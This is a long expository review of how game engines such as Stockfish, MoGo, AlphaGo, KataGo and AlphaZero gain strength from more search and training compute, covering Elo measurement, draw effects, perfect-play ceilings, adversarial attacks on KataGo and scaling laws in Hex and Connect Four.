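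Several rating measures have similar names but give different values for the same match. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports 500 games in which a new version of Stockfish beat Stockfish 15 with 223 wins, 43 losses and 234 draws. The new version's lead is 131 in Elo, or 286 if draws are ignored. The site's "gamepair Elo", which treats each pair of games as a single game, gives 307, and the Stockfish developers' normalized formula gives 157.

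Release announcements use two of these measures, Elo and the ratio of game pairs won to pairs lost. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo on its predecessor and won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Progress per release looks steady when measured in Elo but much slower when measured in pairs. The "up to" figures come from the most favourable test, and test conditions may have differed between the releases.

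### The ceiling set by perfect play

Draws also limit how high an Elo rating can go. If an engine is sure of scoring at least a fraction $s$ of the points against any opponent, no opponent can have a true lead over it of more than $400\log_{10}((1-s)/s)$ Elo.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has tried to work out where that limit lies. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, had the engine Rybka 3 score the moves of human players and compared the average size of their errors with their ratings. The data for players rated 2200 to 2700 fit the line

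$$\text{rating} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{average error}$$

which puts a player with no errors at 3571. As a check, he considered a human rated 2800 who manages one draw in fifty games against some opponent. That is a score of 1 per cent, so the opponent can be at most about 800 points stronger, or 3600. The magazine profile *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* quotes Regan giving the same figure for perfect play, at a time when he put engines at 3200 to 3300.

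The line extends almost 900 points past the strongest players in its data, and newer data change the endpoint considerably. In seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan reports an endpoint of 3193 from a straight line fitted to games from late 2024 and about 3500 from a curve fitted to games from January 2025. Online blitz games give over 4600, on the playing site's own, higher scale. The engine that judges the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 in this analysis, and Regan thinks any estimate above 3100 needs support from other evidence.

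In the notes, Regan argues differently. He thinks it plausible that today's best engines, with two hours a side and a little randomness in their choice of moves, could score at least 25 per cent against any opponent. If Stockfish 17 can do this, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which puts the ceiling in the 3800s. Regan settles on a range of 3500 to 4000. This estimate depends heavily on the 25 per cent figure, which nobody can test without a perfect opponent. If Stockfish could score only 5 per cent against such an opponent, the ceiling would be about 510 points above it.

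Extrapolating other trends gives much higher figures. A straight line through draw rates reaches 100 per cent near 5200 Elo. Houdini 1.5a gained an average of 66 Elo per ply of search depth up to 20 plies. Extending that gain to the end of an 80-ply game gives about 6900 Elo, and extending it to the end of a 128-ply game, a typical length for engines, would give 10,000. The last two figures assume that the gain per ply never falls, but it fell in the Fritz matches.

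"Perfect play" is also ambiguous. A player that never turned a draw into a loss, but picked at random among all the drawing moves, might let Stockfish draw every game easily and end up with about the same rating as Stockfish. Regan's argument avoids this ambiguity by considering every possible opponent, including one that knows which positions Stockfish handles badly.

By their published ratings, current engines are near or above several of these ceilings. Stockfish 18 is rated 3665 in the slowest games on Computer Chess Index, and Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3792 on eight processors on the CCRL blitz list (2026). In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), the journalist Frederic Friedel predicts that nothing will ever exceed 4000, for reasons inherent to the game. According to Banks, sixteen engines were above 4000 a few weeks later on the CCRL list for Fischer random chess, which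 shuffles the starting pieces. This does not refute Friedel or Regan, because the list is for a different game and has its own zero point, while Regan's ceiling is on the human scale.

Elo ratings have no ceiling if they are calculated only from wins and losses, ignoring draws. If chess is a draw with best play, a perfect player never loses from the normal starting position, so its ratio of wins to losses is infinite against any opponent who ever blunders. The Elo gain per doubling therefore doesn't have to fall towards zero, as it eventually would if there were a finite ceiling.

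### Self-play and separate rating lists

Matches between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate its progress. The online post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that Stockfish gained 631 Elo from version 3 to version 13 in its developers' own tests, but only 379 on the CCRL list, where it plays many other engines. Over the roughly eight years between those versions, Stockfish gained 79 Elo a year in the developers' tests and 47 on the CCRL list.

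The likely reason is that two versions of Stockfish share most of their code and evaluate most positions similarly. The newer one has few weaknesses that the older one lacks, so its improvements decide a large share of the games, whereas other differences in style and knowledge decide many games against an unrelated engine. Test conditions probably contribute too, since the choice of openings alone more than doubled version 17's lead over version 14.

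Elo also assumes that leads add up, and sometimes they don't. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, played Stockfish 15.1 against itself at three weakened settings. The middle setting won all 200 games against the lowest. The highest scored 93.8 per cent against the middle, a lead of 470 Elo, but only 93.9 per cent against the lowest, a lead of 474. No single set of three ratings fits these results. The engine makes random errors at weakened settings, so leads may well add up better between full-strength engines.

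Flick and colleagues also found that draw rates depend on more than playing strength. With the same chess settings, the lowest setting drew 1.1 per cent of its games on a shared server and 18.8 per cent on a laptop with a newly written program to run the games. Draws can therefore compress rating gaps by different amounts for two testers who use the same engine and nominal time limit.

Rating lists differ in their openings, time limits, hardware, opponents and rating software, and each has its own zero point. In September 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on the CCRL's Fischer random list and 3829 on its list for Chess324, another game with shuffled pieces. Banks advises readers to consult many lists when comparing engines.

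Comparing engines across decades is also difficult because they are too far apart in strength for direct matches to measure the gap. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes 1,000 games on a modern computer between a recent Stockfish and Rebel 6.0, a leading engine of the 1990s. Stockfish won them all, which shows only that its lead was at least about 1,130 Elo. A chain of matches between engines of intermediate strength would give an estimate of the lead, but the errors from each match would accumulate.

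### The decline that remains

A better measure largely removes an apparent decline in how much Stockfish benefited from 20 per cent more time after its change to a neural evaluation. The decline appeared in tournaments, and the developers have since played each version directly against a copy with 20 per cent more time. *Useful data* reports an average gain of 34 Elo for versions 7 to 11 and 30 for versions 12 to 17.1. On normalized game-pair Elo, the gains were 30 and 31 respectively, a difference well within the sampling error. These matches give little reason to think that the neural network reduced the benefit of extra time.

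The decline with longer search is more robust. The table compares the first and last gains in Gaviota's series and in Heinz's matches with Fritz, and two ranges of thinking time for Stockfish 14 in its match with version 17. The draw-free measure uses only wins and losses for Gaviota and Fritz, and normalized game-pair Elo for Stockfish. The last column gives the fall in average superiority under the threshold model described earlier, which needs separate counts of wins, draws and losses.

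| Comparison | Fall in Elo gain | Fall on draw-free measure | Fall in threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaviota: doubling 128,000 nodes instead of 2,000 | 36% | 8% | 24% |
| Fritz 6: twelfth ply instead of sixth | 47% | 23% | 36% |
| Stockfish 14, unbalanced openings: 60 to 240 s instead of 10 to 40 s | 39% | 15% | – |
| Stockfish 14, ordinary openings: 60 to 240 s instead of 10 to 40 s | 46% | 21% | – |

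Gaviota's 8 per cent fall is barely larger than the scatter in Hair's figures. The falls for Fritz and Stockfish are too large to be chance, even on the draw-free measures, which probably understate them. If the threshold model is roughly right, draws explain about a third of Gaviota's decline in Elo and a quarter of Fritz's.

The two ranges for Stockfish 14 are 2.6 doublings of time apart, so its Elo gain shrank by 17 to 21 per cent with each doubling, and its gain in normalized game-pair Elo shrank by 6 to 9 per cent. At those rates, the Elo gain halves after three or four doublings, and the normalized game-pair gain halves after eight to eleven.

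## Returns to search in Go and shogi

Chess could be an unusual game for measuring returns to search, because strong engines draw so many of their games. Go has almost no draws. White gets a bonus for moving second, usually 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. Draws therefore don't distort Go ratings as they do chess ratings, so if the gain from doubling the search still falls in Go, draws can't be the reason.

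### Go before neural networks

MoGo was one of the strongest Go programs when Monte Carlo tree search still relied on random playouts. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) matched it against copies with twice as many playouts per move, on the full 19×19 board and the small 9×9 board.

| Playouts per move | Score, 9×9 | Elo gained, 9×9 | Score, 19×19 | Elo gained, 19×19 |
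|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the small Go board, each doubling of playouts added about 8 per cent less strength than the one before, a smaller decline than the 13 or 14 per cent measured for chess engines. On the full board, the gain shrank by 11 per cent per doubling up to 16,000 playouts and by about 30 per cent per doubling after that. Doubling also came to add little in Havannah, a connection game, where the program's best version scored only 52 per cent with 10,000 playouts against itself with 5,000.

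These are self-play results, and MoGo gained less against other opponents. In 2008 the programmer Don Dailey ran a large study on the small board. He rated MoGo at a series of levels, each with twice the playouts of the one before, in a pool that included many copies of MoGo. Rémi Coulom, the inventor of Monte Carlo tree search, suspected that self-play was distorting the ratings, so Dailey played ten of the levels only against GNU Go, an older program of a different kind. McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded the results to GNU Go's developers. Over nine doublings MoGo gained 1,782 Elo in the pool (198 per doubling) but 1,315 against GNU Go (146 per doubling). The average gain per doubling fell in both cases, from 266 Elo over the first four doublings to 144 over the last five in the pool, and from 203 to 101 against GNU Go.

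The gap between gains in self-play and gains against other programs seems to have been larger on the full board. When one of MoGo's programmers raised its playouts from one million per game to eight million, its score against GNU Go rose from 50 to 84 per cent, a gain of 96 Elo per doubling. A million playouts per game is several thousand per move, and in that range MoGo gained well over 200 Elo per doubling against itself. This fits Coulom's rule of thumb, given in the forum discussion *Go questions*, that a gain against another Monte Carlo program was usually about half as large against GNU Go. He thought it might be even smaller against people. Sometimes he measured an improvement of 100 Elo in his program Crazy Stone and then saw almost no change when it played humans online.

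In his 2010 work on parallel tree search, Richard Segal played the Go program Fuego against copies of itself with twice as much time and found that the gain shrank with every doubling. A curve fitted to the results levelled off well below the play of human experts. Segal estimated that Fuego, running on a competition machine with 128 threads, was already within 500 Elo of its maximum strength. He cautioned that this maximum might not be real, because the worst-case theory for Monte Carlo tree search allows improvement so slow that curve fitting could not distinguish it from a ceiling.

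Segal wanted to learn how many processors such a search could use. *Performance analysis of a 240 thread tournament level MCTS Go program* (Mirsoleimani, Plaat and colleagues, 2014) reports that he simulated an ideal machine and found that, with an hour per game, 64 threads gave a nearly perfect speed-up. This depended on virtual loss, in which the program temporarily counts an unfinished playout as a loss so that other threads explore elsewhere. When Mirsoleimani and his colleagues ran Fuego on a real processor at one second per move, the copy with twice the threads won 70 per cent of its games at first and 58 per cent when it had 32 threads against 16. Its advantage fell from 147 Elo to 56, though with 200 games per match the last figure could be anything from 8 to 106. Parallel threads waste some of their work, so part of this fall has nothing to do with Go. But that waste can't explain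 Segal's result for Fuego on a single thread.

Bourki and colleagues blamed the random playouts. Their clearest example is a *semeai*, a race in which each side tries to capture the other's group of stones first. In one position Black has already won the race by two moves and should play elsewhere, as even a beginner can see. MoGo always did so with 1,000 playouts, but only 58 per cent of the time with 30,000. The random games misjudged the race in a consistent direction, so averaging more of them reduced the noise but not the bias. They tried adding a solver for such races, with many different settings, but no version scored above 50 per cent against the ordinary MoGo.

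The gains therefore shrank while MoGo and Fuego were still very far from perfect play. In *Go questions*, Coulom put the gap between the best programs and professionals at five handicap stones, or more than 1,000 Elo, and expected that making Crazy Stone a million times faster would not close it. A million-fold speed-up is 20 doublings, so his prediction implied a gain of less than about 50 Elo per doubling against humans. "We need better algorithms," he wrote. Those came with neural networks, which replaced random playouts as the main way to judge a position.

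### AlphaGo's processors

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Its games against other programs are a poor measure of what it gained from hardware, because it hardly ever lost. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the single-machine version won 499 of 500 games against the best rival programs. The multi-machine version won all 500 of its games, according to Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo.

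The 2016 *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo compared configurations of the program with one another at two seconds per move. Graphics processors (GPUs) ran the neural networks, and ordinary processors (CPUs) did the rest of the computation.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Elo per doubling of GPUs since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
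| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

The values in the last column are too erratic to serve as a curve of returns to search. The first four rows all used 40 search threads, which probably spent most of their time waiting when they shared a single GPU, so the second GPU removed a bottleneck. Between the fourth and fifth rows, AlphaGo moved from one machine to a cluster, which added communication delays, and the smallest cluster used only 12 search threads. That move added just 47 Elo with eight times as many GPUs. The average gain was 108 Elo per doubling of GPUs within the cluster versions, and 54 from the best single machine to the largest cluster.

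A second series in the same paper kept the hardware at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and raised the number of search threads from 1 to 32. The five doublings added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 Elo. These gains decline more regularly, but extra threads only use processors that were idle, and each thread adds less as fewer processors remain idle.

According to Wikipedia, the cluster with 176 GPUs won 77 per cent of its games against the single machine. That win rate implies a lead of 210 Elo, slightly less than the 250 given by the ratings in the table.

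### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

After programs adopted neural networks, the gain from doubling the search was large again, even for programs that were already superhuman. ELF OpenGo, which researchers at Facebook built on AlphaZero's design, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that doubling the playouts still added about 200 Elo to their final network. They took this as a sign that the network was limiting the program's strength, since a better network would have left less for search to correct.

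Kai Laskos got similar figures from a commercial program, a version of Crazy Stone with a neural network. His paper *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines* reports matches in which one side had ten seconds per move and the other had five. The side with more time won 58 of 80 games on a phone, a gain of 168 Elo, and 56 of 80 on a computer about ten times as fast, a gain of 147 Elo. With so few games, each gain is uncertain by 70 Elo or more in either direction, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Laskos also converted the gains to amateur Go ranks, which cover more Elo the stronger the players are. Doubling the time was worth 0.87 ranks on the phone and 0.63 on the computer, but most of that decline occurs because each rank covers more Elo at the computer's higher level of play.

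The most useful series is for KataGo, an open-source engine much stronger than ELF OpenGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) plots the ratings of several KataGo networks against the logarithm of visits per move. The lines are roughly straight and have similar shapes for weak and strong networks. Compared with no search, 8 visits per move added about 325 Elo to the strongest network's rating, and 512 visits added about 1,762.

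Playing without search amounts to one visit, so the first figure covers three doublings and the second covers nine.

| Visits per move | Doublings | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 3 | 325 | 108 |
| 8 to 512 | 6 | 1,437 | 240 |
| 1 to 512 | 9 | 1,762 | 196 |

The line is not quite straight, since the gain per doubling is more than twice as large after 8 visits. This may be because a search with only a few visits can do little except confirm the network's first choice. The gain may fall again later. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an older KataGo network at 80,000 visits by extending its line from 1,600 visits, which added about 834 Elo, or 148 per doubling. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because the figure is an extrapolation for a different network.

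All these ratings come from games among KataGo networks. If KataGo's gains shrank against unrelated opponents by as much as MoGo's did, 196 Elo per doubling would become something like 80 to 145. Wang and colleagues linked KataGo's ratings to the human scale through a series of comparisons that starts from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins. They estimated that the strongest network plays at the level of a weak professional without search, becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, and is more than 600 Elo above the best human at 512. Each comparison assumes that a lead over one opponent carries over to another.

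### Opponents that search doesn't beat

That assumption fails badly against a second network, which the same researchers trained purely to beat KataGo. Its training took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The network learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until a move or so before the capture. The attacking network is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat easily.

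KataGo's results against the attacker improved only slowly with more search. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo was 623 Elo behind at 4,096 visits and 164 behind at ten million. It gained about 41 Elo per doubling of visits against this opponent, perhaps a quarter of what it gains against itself. The tests at one and ten million visits had only 50 games each, but the true gain per doubling is unlikely to be below 30 Elo or above 50.

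This is an extreme case of MoGo's trouble with capturing races. KataGo's network misjudged a type of position that rarely came up in self-play, and the search relied on that network to evaluate the positions it reached. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

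KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. In 2024 several members of the team tested three more thorough defences: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different architecture. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same attack. Ratings measure average strength against the usual opponents, so KataGo's high average and steady gain per doubling did not reveal this weakness.

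### AlphaZero and the evidence from shogi

There is much less evidence on shogi than on chess or Go, and most of it comes from AlphaZero. In 2017, Silver and colleagues published curves of AlphaZero's rating against thinking time for chess and shogi, but not for Go. They compared it with Stockfish in chess and with Elmo, a champion engine that used alpha-beta search, in shogi. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than its rival did in both games, and Silver and colleagues thought this cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better suited to them.

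Stockfish's developers disputed the conditions of the chess match. Tord Romstad, one of the engine's original authors, complained that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, that the version was a year old, that it ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table was much too small. The small table would also have flattened Stockfish's curve, because at 70 million positions a second the engine examined over 4 billion positions in a minute, and one gigabyte could hold only a small fraction of them.

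DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer 2018 paper in *Science*. Stockfish got a larger hash table and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of 52 Elo, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish. It still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the time. We can't tell from these results how steep Stockfish's curve would have been with better settings, because the two engines used such different hardware that equal time did not mean equal compute.

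The same paper allows a rough estimate for shogi. AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo with equal time and 46 per cent with a hundredth of Elmo's time, a difference of about 434 Elo over 6.6 doublings, or 65 per doubling. Elmo was an unrelated engine, so self-play did not inflate the figure. But two results are too few to show whether the gain per doubling was falling within that range. The prominent Japanese engines, such as Bonanza, YaneuraOu and dlshogi, lack a well-documented series of doublings like those for Houdini or MoGo, so it is unclear whether an alpha-beta engine gains more from a doubling in shogi than in chess.

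### Why the games differ

AlphaZero's 2017 matches allow a simple comparison of draw rates because the same program played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go. The table also lists, for each game, the number of legal moves in a typical position and one measured gain for a strong engine.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | about 35 | about 80 | about 200 |
| Draws in AlphaZero's 100 games | 72 | 2 | 0 |
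| Elo per doubling | 73 | 65 | about 200 |
| Source of the gain | Stockfish, self-play | AlphaZero against Elmo | ELF OpenGo, self-play |

Draws explain part of the gap between chess and Go. If half the games between two copies of a Go engine ended in draws, and the other games split in the same ratio as before, a gain of 200 Elo would appear as a gain of about 92. But draws can't explain why the shogi figure is so low. Self-play might account for half or more of the gap between shogi and Go, and AlphaZero's games against Elmo were also much longer than most Go tests.

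This ranking is the opposite of what the number of legal moves would suggest, but real Go engines do not search every move. If an engine did, doubling its nodes would add $\log 2/\log b$ plies, where $b$ is the number of moves per position. That is 0.19 plies in chess, 0.16 in shogi and 0.13 in Go. Participants in the early Go discussions used this argument to predict poor returns from faster computers. AlphaGo's network cut the moves worth considering from 250 to about 10, according to an estimate in a Papernotes summary of the AlphaGo paper. With 10 moves per position, a doubling adds 0.30 plies.

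A longer game also gives a small advantage more time to build up. If each move adds an independent amount to the stronger side's margin, the average lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the random variation grows only with the square root. The lead measured in standard deviations therefore also grows with the square root. The full Go board has 4.5 times as many points as the small one and games on it last proportionally longer, so the lead from a doubling should be about 2.1 times as large. In the MoGo matches it was 2.4 times as large at 1,000 playouts, 2.1 at 4,000 and 2.0 at 16,000. At 256,000 it was smaller on the full board than on the small one, so by then MoGo's weaknesses must have reduced its lead much more in the longer game.

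These differences do not appear in historical data. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from several decades and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo in chess and 246 in Go, or 73 and 74 per doubling. But programs that used more compute were usually newer and had better software as well. The figures therefore combine gains from compute and software, and the similarity between the games may be a coincidence.

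Distance from perfect play is the hardest difference to measure. In the forum discussion *Strength as error distribution*, one participant put perfect Go about 3.5 ranks above KataGo. Another put a rank at that level at 430 Elo, because by KataGo's own evaluations passing on the first move cuts Black's winning chances from 44 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Together, these informal guesses imply that KataGo has about 1,500 Elo left to gain, compared with about 200 for Stockfish by Regan's argument. Progress on the small board fits the idea that room for improvement matters. In *CGOS max rating graph*, Yamashita (2020) charted the best ratings on a server for Go programs and found that they jumped on the full board after neural networks arrived, while the small board proved very hard to improve on.

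A flat curve is nonetheless poor evidence that an engine is close to perfect. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, and found that each doubling beyond 400,000 nodes per move added only 1 to 7 Elo. Another participant asked why Leela was then playing badly in a major engine championship, where it usually searched more than 800,000 nodes. Like MoGo, it gained little from extra search even though other programs could still beat it.

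## Returns to training compute in engines that learn

Engines such as AlphaZero and KataGo use compute to train a network before a match and to search during it. More search during the match does not change the network.

### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded AlphaGo in 2017, became superhuman at Go without studying a single human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

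1. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. Its weights start out random, so at first both are worthless.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations explores the position, using the network as its guide. It usually settles on much stronger moves than the network would pick on its own.
3. The program picks a move according to the search's visit counts, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
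4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over and guides the searches in the next games.

AlphaZero later dropped the test in the last step and always used the newest network. In the fourth step, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

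$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. For each move $a$, $\pi_a$ is its share of the search's visits and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The network learns to predict the move probabilities a search would produce, and the next search starts from a better prediction. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves the program by a small amount.

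AlphaGo Zero trains on its own games, so better play gives it better training data, whereas Stockfish gains nothing from playing well. This makes AlphaGo Zero a real, if narrow, case of a program whose output improves the program. Only the network's weights improve, and people still choose the search rule, the training method and the size of the network. A better network doesn't produce games any faster, since every move still takes 1,600 simulations. The feedback improves the quality of the data, and the learning curves show whether that is enough to make progress accelerate.

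### The learning curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. Its rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested were likely. It learned individual skills in a less predictable order, and picked up ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

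A second run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, with a network twice as deep. Its final rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each of its three games. The table uses results from Silver and colleagues to show when it passed a strong rival in each game and how far ahead it was in a match at the end of training.

| Game | Rival | AlphaZero passed it after | Final lead |
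|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 steps (4 hours) | 100 Elo |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 steps (under 2 hours) | 402 Elo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 steps (8 hours) | no match reported |

In chess, the first 43 per cent of training took AlphaZero from random moves to the level of a champion engine, and the remaining 57 per cent added about 100 Elo. After reaching champion level, AlphaZero gained about 80 Elo per doubling of training steps in chess and 150 in shogi. The true gains from training are probably lower, because AlphaZero passed its rivals in games at one second per move, while the final matches allowed a minute per move, and AlphaZero benefited more than its rivals from the extra time.

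### Jones's experiments with Hex

The shape of a curve is hard to infer from only two points. Jones measured whole curves in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and no draws, and its board can be any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the amount of training.

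For "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games", Andy Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair on the same board size. He set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero.

Jones then took the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute and fitted a curve to these frontiers. If $C$ is the compute in floating-point operations and $b$ is the width of the board, the rating is

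$$510\log_{10}C - 430b - 4400$$

except that it cannot fall below random play, at $570 - 270b$, or rise above perfect play, at 0. On the 9×9 board, random play comes to −1860. By this curve, training has no effect until about 4 trillion operations. Each doubling after that adds just over 150 Elo, and the agents reach perfect play about 12 doublings later.

Making the board one row wider multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and roughly doubles the compute needed for any improvement over random play. (Jones writes that the latter quadruples, which does not match his fitted numbers.) A curve fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit.

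The flat stretch at the start is a kind of threshold, because training that ends within it does not raise the rating. After that, the rating climbs steadily, without a jump.

Because each doubling of compute adds the same amount of Elo, the training loop improves more and more slowly over time, even though the quality of its training data keeps rising. Jones could train an agent to perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. If such a run follows the fitted line, the last 150 Elo take an hour and a half, the 150 before that take 45 minutes, and the 150 before those take about 22 minutes.

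### Do two games in three follow from a simple model?

Under Jones's rule, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. He tentatively explained the rule with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player who draws two thirds of the numbers wins two thirds of the games. Similarly, each Hex agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent that picks the better strategy wins.

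The toy game gives a prediction for every ratio of compute, not just two to one. The table compares these predictions with Jones's fitted curve and with the exponent of 0.55 that Neumann and Gros measured for Connect Four and Pentago.

| Compute advantage | Toy game | Hex, fitted curve | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 66.7% | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| 10× | 90.9% | 95.0% | 78.0% |
| 100× | 99.0% | 99.7% | 92.6% |

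Hex agents gain more from compute than the toy game predicts. With 100 times the opponent's compute, an agent's fitted odds of winning are about 350 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in the toy game. In case non-transitive results had distorted these ratings, Jones also rated the agents only by their games against one top agent. That gave a slope of 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or a 74 per cent win rate for a doubling, even further from the toy game's two thirds.

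Agents for Connect Four and Pentago gain much less than the toy game predicts. Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent is so much lower than Jones's exponent for Hex. The games differ, and Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

Letting the pool of strategies grow as some power of compute would rescue the toy game, but the game could then fit any constant gain per doubling and would no longer explain the size of that gain. Jones wrote that, on his evidence, the match could only count as serendipity. The finding that carries over between these games is that rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until play is nearly perfect.

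### Training in place of search

Jones also varied how many nodes his trained 9×9 agents searched when they played, from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training compute, an agent could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one node. Each doubling of training compute therefore cut the search needed by a factor of about 2.3.

He had expected search to need much less compute than training, and the rate at which one could be traded for the other surprised him. On reflection, he thought the difference was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might encounter.

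At Jones's rate, one per cent more training saves about 1.18 per cent of the search needed for the same strength. If an engine uses $T$ compute for training and $S$ for all the searches it will ever run, more training reduces total compute as long as $T$ is less than $1.18S$. An engine therefore reaches a given strength with the least total compute when its training uses about 1.18 times as much as all its later play combined. An engine that will play billions of moves should get far more training than one built for a single match. This assumes that Jones's rate holds outside small-board Hex, which nobody has shown.

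AlphaGo Zero is an example of training substituting for search in Go. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, simply playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 using search on 176 GPUs.

A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can search less within a time limit. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents a fixed amount of compute per move, so agents with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, beyond which strength stopped improving. That size was larger when the agents had more compute per move.

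### Bigger networks, and when they play worse

In the same experiments, Neumann and Gros trained networks from 4 to 256 neurons wide. With enough training, doubling the number of weights added about 105 Elo in both Connect Four and Pentago. Strength therefore grew as network size to the power of 0.88 when compute was plentiful, and as compute to the power of 0.55 when each budget went to a network of the best size. Both can be true only if the best size grows as compute to the power of

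$$\frac{0.55}{0.88} \approx 0.62$$

and the sizes of their best agents followed this prediction closely. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4 times as large and train for about 2.4 times as many steps. The best run for a given budget also stops long before the network has finished improving, because a larger network would have used the remaining compute better.

If the same law held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of both programs' learning curves as a possible sign of this. However, they tested far simpler networks on far smaller games. DeepMind also had a reason to use smaller networks, since they allow more search in a timed game.

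The law did not hold in Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them. Doubling the training compute still added about 45 Elo, but the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. A large network can represent any strategy that a small one can, so size alone can't explain this. Agents trained with other settings later got higher ratings, so perfect play wasn't the limit either.

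*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same reversal in checkers and looks for the cause in the training data. In all four games, a few positions are very common and most are rare, with a position's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The agents predicted the common positions best, even though those were the hardest to solve by search. In Connect Four and Pentago, the common positions come near the start of the game. Oware and checkers remove pieces as the game goes on, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions.

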